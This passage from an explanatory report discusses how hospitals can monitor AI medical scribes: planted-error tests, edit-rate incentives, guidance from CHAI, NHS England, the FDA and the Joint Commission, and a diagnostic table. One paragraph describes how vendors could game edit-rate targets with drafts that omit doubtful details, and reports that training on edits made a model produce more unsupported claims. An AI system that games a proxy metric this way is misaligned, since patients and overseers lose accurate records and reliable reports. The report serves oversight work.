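A test on past or invented visits can't hurt a patient, but clinicians know it is a test and may read more carefully than usual. Placing errors in the drafts of real visits would avoid this problem, but no hospital appears to have published an attempt. The nearest precedent in medicine is the study that mixed mammograms with known diagnoses into routine screening. Those were extra cases, so the researchers did not have to falsify anything about a patient who was waiting for a result.

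Suppose a hospital planted an error in one of every 50 drafts and had software reveal it when the clinician tried to sign. Over 10,000 drafts, it would plant 200 errors. If clinicians caught 35% of them, 130 would remain at signing, and only the software would keep them out of the record. If the software failed once in 1,000 times, about one planted error would reach the record for every 77,000 drafts. If 13% of all drafts were signed with a real error in them, clinicians would sign about 10,000 faulty notes over the same 77,000 drafts.

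The added risk looks tiny by comparison, and the results could help the hospital reduce the much larger one. But the hospital would have created the added risk itself, in the record of a patient who had not agreed to it. Catching the error at signing may also be too late to prevent every consequence. Other software may already have used the draft to suggest an order or a billing code, and a physician may repeat a wrong dose to a nurse before signing the note. Message drafts are riskier still, because the patient can read the reply as soon as the clinician sends it.

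Staff could reasonably regard secret tests as a trap, especially if their managers see individual results. Telling them about the tests is fairer, but they would then probably check more carefully, so the measured catch rate would be higher than the usual rate. A hospital that ran the tests permanently might welcome that, since patients would benefit from the extra care.

For most hospitals, an independent check of drafts and signed notes is the better choice because it measures how often clinicians catch real errors, without anyone having to add errors. It takes a lot of time, though, since at an error rate of 20% reviewers must read about 1,000 drafts to find 200 errors. Simulated drafts with planted errors are suited to training and to comparing two review screens, where the exact catch rate matters less.

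### Rewards for low edit rates

Managers and vendors like a low edit rate because it suggests that the scribe saves time. If a clinic praises or pays its physicians for low rates, the quickest way to comply is to sign drafts unchanged. Physicians could also make their corrections where the log doesn't cover them, such as in a later addendum, or use the scribe only for simple visits. They would make fewer stylistic edits too, which is the time saving the clinic wanted, but the clinic would reward them equally for leaving in an awkward phrase or a wrong dose.

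Vendors have more ways to lower the edit rate. A vendor whose fee depends on the rate could write shorter drafts that omit doubtful details, leaving clinicians fewer statements to correct. It could also fill drafts with text from the patient's last note, or train its model on every edit, a practice that led models to make more unsupported claims in one experiment. An engineering team could end up doing the same things without bad intentions if it tests two versions and keeps the one with fewer edits.

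The vendor may also calculate the figure, as at UC Davis. Biro, Pines and colleagues point out that vendors have little access to a hospital's operational data and often rely on indirect signs, such as how much clinicians use the product. Those signs matter commercially, so a hospital should calculate them itself before relying on them to renew a contract.

Targets for time and income can weaken review even if nobody sets a target for edits. CHAI's reference points for a scribe include at least 0.9 minutes less documentation per appointment, 2.8% more visits a week and 5.8% more billable work. If a clinician's drafts were as long as Melbourne's, not reading them would save most of those 0.9 minutes. CHAI warns that time savings are not evidence of safety and asks organisations to report productivity alongside note quality and the burden of review, but a finance department could easily track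 only productivity.

Rewarding high edit rates would be no better, since a physician can raise the rate by changing "patient" to "pt" in every note. A hospital gets more from edit rates if it uses them to decide which notes to check and bases rewards on something else.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

CHAI's 2026 framework for ambient AI contains more than two dozen measures, including error rates, speech-recognition accuracy for different groups of patients, and burnout, but none of how much clinicians edit. It calls on hospitals to require clinician review and sign-off for 100% of AI-generated notes and to confirm this from workflow settings and audit logs. Those sources can show that every note was signed before it entered the record, but a note signed after five seconds also counts towards the 100%.

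CHAI treats clinicians' preference for AI summaries as a sign of usefulness but not as a proxy for correctness or safety. The same caution should apply to acceptance rates, because clinicians accept drafts for many of the same reasons they prefer them.

The Digital Medicine Society, an American non-profit, includes adoption and override rates in its playbook for health AI as measures of use, and lists outcomes and accuracy separately. The playbook's plan for problems is for the hospital to pause the tool, then recalibrate it, and finally retire it.

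NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* names automation bias as a risk. Users must review and approve every output before anyone acts on it, and organisations must keep auditing their clinical documentation. NHS England also wants each organisation to collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. For ongoing monitoring, it suggests using error reports, usage data, and comparisons of the supplier's reported performance with what the organisation observes. Usage data could include edits, but the guidance sets no target for them.

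NHS England's register of approved suppliers doesn't replace local checks. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only does preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. It plans to publish further guidance in 2026 and 2027 on evaluation and monitoring.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that clinicians can't feasibly oversee every output of generative AI, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025). The paper concludes that systematic monitoring is required and proposes a standard record of each use of an AI system, linked to the patient's outcome. If the FDA is right, hospitals can't rely only on a rule that clinicians must review every note. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered tools had a plan for surveillance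 after launch.

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has issued guidance with CHAI that asks hospitals to test AI tools on their own patients and then monitor them continuously for declining performance and bias. The guidance leaves many details to the hospitals, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The Joint Commission also offers a voluntary certification that covers monitoring. The certification applies to the hospital's practices and does not approve individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In an interview with Healthcare Dive, the certification's backers stressed that hospitals should keep a register of their AI products and track changes to them. These records would help explain sudden changes in edit rates.

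Hospitals therefore have to choose most of their measures themselves. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how a panel of clinicians, researchers and data specialists rated possible scribe measures from 1 to 9. A measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This is sensible for a first set, but a feasibility threshold favours data that the record system already collects. It could exclude independent checks of signed notes, which are among the hardest measures to organise.

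*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's approach and recommends that a monitoring plan name, for each measure, when to review it, who must act on a change and what that person should do. It also acknowledges that the cost is a problem for hospitals with few resources. A hospital that can't afford regular audits could at least agree in advance what to check when a pattern appears, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether a falling edit rate is good news.

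| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits down, review time down | Better drafts that need less work, or weaker checking | Compare unedited signed notes with their transcripts |
| Edits down, review time steady | Better drafts, less restyling, or clinicians who speak more clearly for the scribe | Sort a sample of edits into corrections, outside information and style |
| Edits down suddenly on one day | New model, new template or a change in the log | Confirm what changed, then audit drafts from both versions, especially for omissions |
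| Edits down slowly, same version | Habit, more text carried forward, or heavy editors leaving | Follow the same clinicians over time and audit their signed notes |
| Edits up suddenly after an update | Worse drafts or an unwelcome format | Read the new edits the same week, and ask the vendor to restore the old version if they correct consequential errors |
| Edits up, corrections steady | New billing rules, a new template or new staff | Compare the same clinicians before and after |
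| Median steady, but more unedited and more heavily edited notes | Some clinicians check less while drafts fail others | Split the figures by clinician and specialty |
| One specialty edits heavily or discards most drafts | Missing specialty detail, poor audio or a mismatch with the record system | Read the edits with the transcripts and watch a few visits |
| One clinician edits nothing | Unread drafts, or corrections made outside the log | Check time on screen and addenda, then audit 20 to 60 signed notes |
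| More replies started from drafts | More accurate drafts, more convenient drafts or more trust | Check a sample of sent replies for errors |
| Corrections down, catch rate for placed errors steady | Fewer errors in the drafts | Confirm with a small audit of drafts |
| Corrections down, catch rate for placed errors down | Weaker checking, perhaps with better drafts as well | Estimate the errors in signed notes, and give clinicians more time or a better review screen |
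| Few complaints, few edits | Good drafts, or errors that nobody notices | Audit a random sample of signed notes |
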